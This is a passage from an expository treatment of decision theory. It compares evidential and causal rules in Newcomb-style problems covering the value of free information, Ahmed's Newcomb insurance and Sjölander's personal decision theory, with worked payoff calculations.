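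The proof assumes that the experiment doesn't change anything relevant. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The proof also assumes that the agent is sure she will respond sensibly to what she learns.

Under the evidential rule, looking can still make things worse, as it does for Skyrms's agent who would rather not see into Newcomb's opaque box. She knows that she will take both boxes after looking. If the million were as likely to be there in that case as when she takes one box without looking, looking would score

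0.95 × 1,001,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 951,000

which is 1,000 more than taking one box without looking. But the predictor is just as reliable about people who look, so the million has a probability of only 0.05 given that she looks and then takes both, and she should pay up to $899,000 to avoid looking. A causal decision theorist will take both boxes whether or not she looks, so a look is worth nothing to her but does no harm.

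An agent who follows the evidential rule should refuse to look even if agreeing to look is not itself bad news. Suppose the predictor never thought of the offer, so that accepting it is no evidence about the box, and the agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. Looking and then taking both boxes now has an evidential score of 501,000, but taking one box without looking still scores 950,000.

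Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, defend such refusals by rejecting Good's principle. They think an agent should make her act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is rational only when it is a way of doing this. The agent with the umbrella makes her act depend on the weather by checking the forecast. The agent who looks into the box will take both boxes whatever she sees, so her act won't depend on its contents. This explains why looking would do her no good, but it's less clear that it explains why she should give up $899,000 to avoid looking.

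Under the causal rule, it can also be rational to refuse free information. In one of Schwarz's two examples in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining, which has nothing to do with the boxes. If a reliable predictor foresaw that she would look, there is $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If the predictor foresaw that she wouldn't, there is $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. Before she decides whether to look, she thinks the two predictions equally likely, so she expects the white box to contain 0.5 × $2 = $1 and the black box 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box. If she does, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box. Under the causal rule she should therefore not look, because looking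 would lead her to take the box with the lower expected value by her current estimate.

In the other example, a psychologist knows which of two boxes the agent would pick without further evidence, and has put $1 in that one. Someone who has seen the boxes offers the agent a note naming the box with the dollar, but she is only 90% sure that the note is true. She is certain to get the dollar if she ignores the note, but if she reads it, she will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

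According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Only CDT values knowledge* (Nielsen 2024) proves that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Schwarz's examples show that this can't hold for every choice about whether to look, so the theorem must rely on assumptions that exclude those examples. It might assume, for example, that looking tells the agent nothing beyond the answer to her question, and that the value of choosing now is the value of the best act she could choose. Skyrms's peek doesn't meet the first assumption, because agreeing to it is evidence about the box. The version in which the predictor never thought of the offer meets both assumptions, and the evidential rule still fails in it while the causal rule passes.

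The causal rule fits the principle that free information can't hurt. This is a real advantage, and it depends less on Newcomb's problem than the friend's advice does, since people who have never thought about causation already accept the principle. But someone who takes one box has to deny the principle only when her choice is evidence about what she would learn, and she already thinks that such evidence should affect what she does.

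### Insurance on the prediction

In 2014 Ahmed turned a causal principle against the causal rule, using a variant called Newcomb insurance, in which the agent makes two decisions in a row. After choosing her boxes, but before opening them, she can bet on whether the predictor was right. Suppose she must take one of two bets:

- a bet that he was right, which wins $500 if he was and loses $2,000 if he wasn't;
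- a bet that he was wrong, which wins $2,000 if he was and loses $500 if he wasn't.

Her total winnings are then

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $1,000,500 | −$2,000 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $999,500 | $2,000 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was right | $999,000 | $1,500 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | $1,003,000 | $500 |

A causal decision theorist who treats the first decision as an ordinary Newcomb problem takes both boxes. She is now 95% sure that the predictor was right, so betting that he was right scores 0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 375, while betting against it scores −375. She makes the first bet and ends up in the third row. But the second row is better by $500 whether or not the million is there. She took both boxes because that was better in each column, and she has the same reason to prefer the second row to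 the third.

An evidential decision theorist takes one box and bets that the predictor was right. This puts her in the first row, which pays $2,500 less than the fourth in each column. That doesn't trouble her, because she doesn't accept that dominance matters when her choices are evidence about which column she is in. Nearly everyone who chooses as she does gets $1,000,500. The test therefore aims to show that causal decision theorists fail by their own standard, and does not show that the evidential rule is better by a neutral one.

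They can reply that a sequence of acts is not an option. When the agent chooses her boxes, she can't also choose her bet, since she will decide on that later. When she bets, she can no longer change which boxes she took. She never rejects a better option that is open to her at the time. If she could choose a whole row at once, the causal rule would never favor the third row. But like the man in Damascus, she couldn't settle on any other row either, because once she settled on the second she would prefer the fourth, and vice versa.

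This reply is correct about what she can choose, but a careful agent will also look ahead. She knows that she will bet on the predictor being right whatever she does with the boxes, so her first decision is between the first row and the third. If m is her credence that the million is there, the causal scores are

- one box: 1,000,500m − 2,000(1 − m)
- both boxes: 999,000m + 1,500(1 − m)

and one box scores higher if m is above 0.7. If she is already fairly sure that she will take one box, she should do so. If she starts at even odds, she should take both and will then end up in the third row. So looking ahead doesn't always save her from the dominated sequence, although every step follows from the causal rule. Anyone who thinks that a rational plan should hold up as a whole will find this troubling.

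Neal argues that a predictor who sorts people into categories can produce a Newcomb problem but not Newcomb insurance, which needs something fantastic, such as a predictor who simulates people's thoughts. The agent might then be the simulation, and her choice might cause the million to be there. Comparing the acts column by column would no longer be a good guide, because the columns might depend on what she does. Neal accepts that the causal rule can be unstable here, but thinks that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

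If he is right, causal decision theorists needn't worry that someone will use this scheme to take their money. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that decision theory should cover all possible problems, not just realistic ones. If so, they still need the reply about options.

### Imposing one rule on everyone

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory does better than another without defining "doing well". His measure makes the wealth test exact by replacing the comparison between existing one-boxers and two-boxers with an intervention. He imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow a decision rule d, perhaps through education. The measure is the average utility people would then have, written E(U(d)).

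In the structural equation model, an agent is one set of values for all the influences that the equations leave out, and a population is a distribution of such agents. Each agent's decision rule D and subjective model M of how things work determine what she does. An agent who follows the evidential rule still maximizes E(U|A = a), and one who follows the causal rule still maximizes E(U(a)), but both estimate these population averages from M. Sjölander proposes *personal decision theory*, under which an agent instead chooses the act that, according to M, would give *her* the highest utility.

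Sjölander proves that, under two assumptions, his rule does at least as well as any other. The first is that people's models are correct about whatever their rule requires them to know. The second is that the rule affects their utility only through the acts it leads to. A rule that made people miserable by making them worry too much would violate the second assumption. Under the same assumptions, the causal rule does at least as well as the evidential one.

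In the smoker's equations, smoking has a value of 3 and cancer a value of −10, and one person in ten gets cancer only if they smoke. If everyone followed the evidential rule, they would all quit and the average utility would be −4.5. If everyone followed the causal rule, they would all smoke and the average would be −2.5. Under personal decision theory, only the one in ten whom smoking would harm would quit. The cancer rate would be 0.45, and the average utility would be 0.9 × 3 − 0.45 × 10 = −1.8.

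This supports personal decision theory less than it seems to. To have a correct model in Sjölander's sense, a person must know exactly what would happen to her if she smoked and if she didn't. Nobody can do better than people who know that and act on it. A causal decision theorist with the same knowledge would make the same choices, since most versions of the causal rule use the agent's own credences, given everything she knows, instead of population averages. Sjölander suspects that some authors have understood the causal rule this way, though he has found no clear statement of that reading.

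The causal rule's lead over the evidential rule also comes partly from the measure, the population's average utility. With correct models, everyone who follows a given rule chooses the same act, and making everyone do *a* gives an average utility of E(U(a)), which is what the causal rule maximizes. Someone who thinks conditional probabilities should guide choice has no reason to accept this measure, but she still has to explain why she would recommend a rule that she agrees would make the population worse off.

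In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption can fail, because the predictor may detect which rule people follow. Sjölander draws an arrow from the agent's rule to the prediction for this reason. With correct models and a sufficiently accurate predictor, people take one box under the evidential rule and both under the other two. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability that he predicts two-boxing when everyone follows the causal rule instead of the evidential one. Then

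E(U(causal)) − E(U(evidential)) = x − zΔ

so the causal rule does better only if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If he would predict two-boxing for 95% of people under the causal rule and 5% under the evidential rule, then Δ is 0.9, and the averages are $51,000 and $950,000. If he uses only facts like age and education, which a new rule wouldn't change, then Δ is 0 and the causal rule does better by $1,000.

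A rule that randomizes may do better still. Let q(p) be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing from people who take both boxes with probability p. Their average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)), and Sjölander finds that in intermediate cases the best p is where the slope of q equals x/z. If q(p) were p², for example, people should take both boxes one time in 2,000, which would earn them 25 cents more on average than always taking just one box.

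A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. If she were the policy-maker and Δ were above 0.001, she would teach people to take one box, because her teaching would cause the predictor to fill more boxes. Someone already standing in front of the boxes can't have that effect, so the measure doesn't settle what that person should do.
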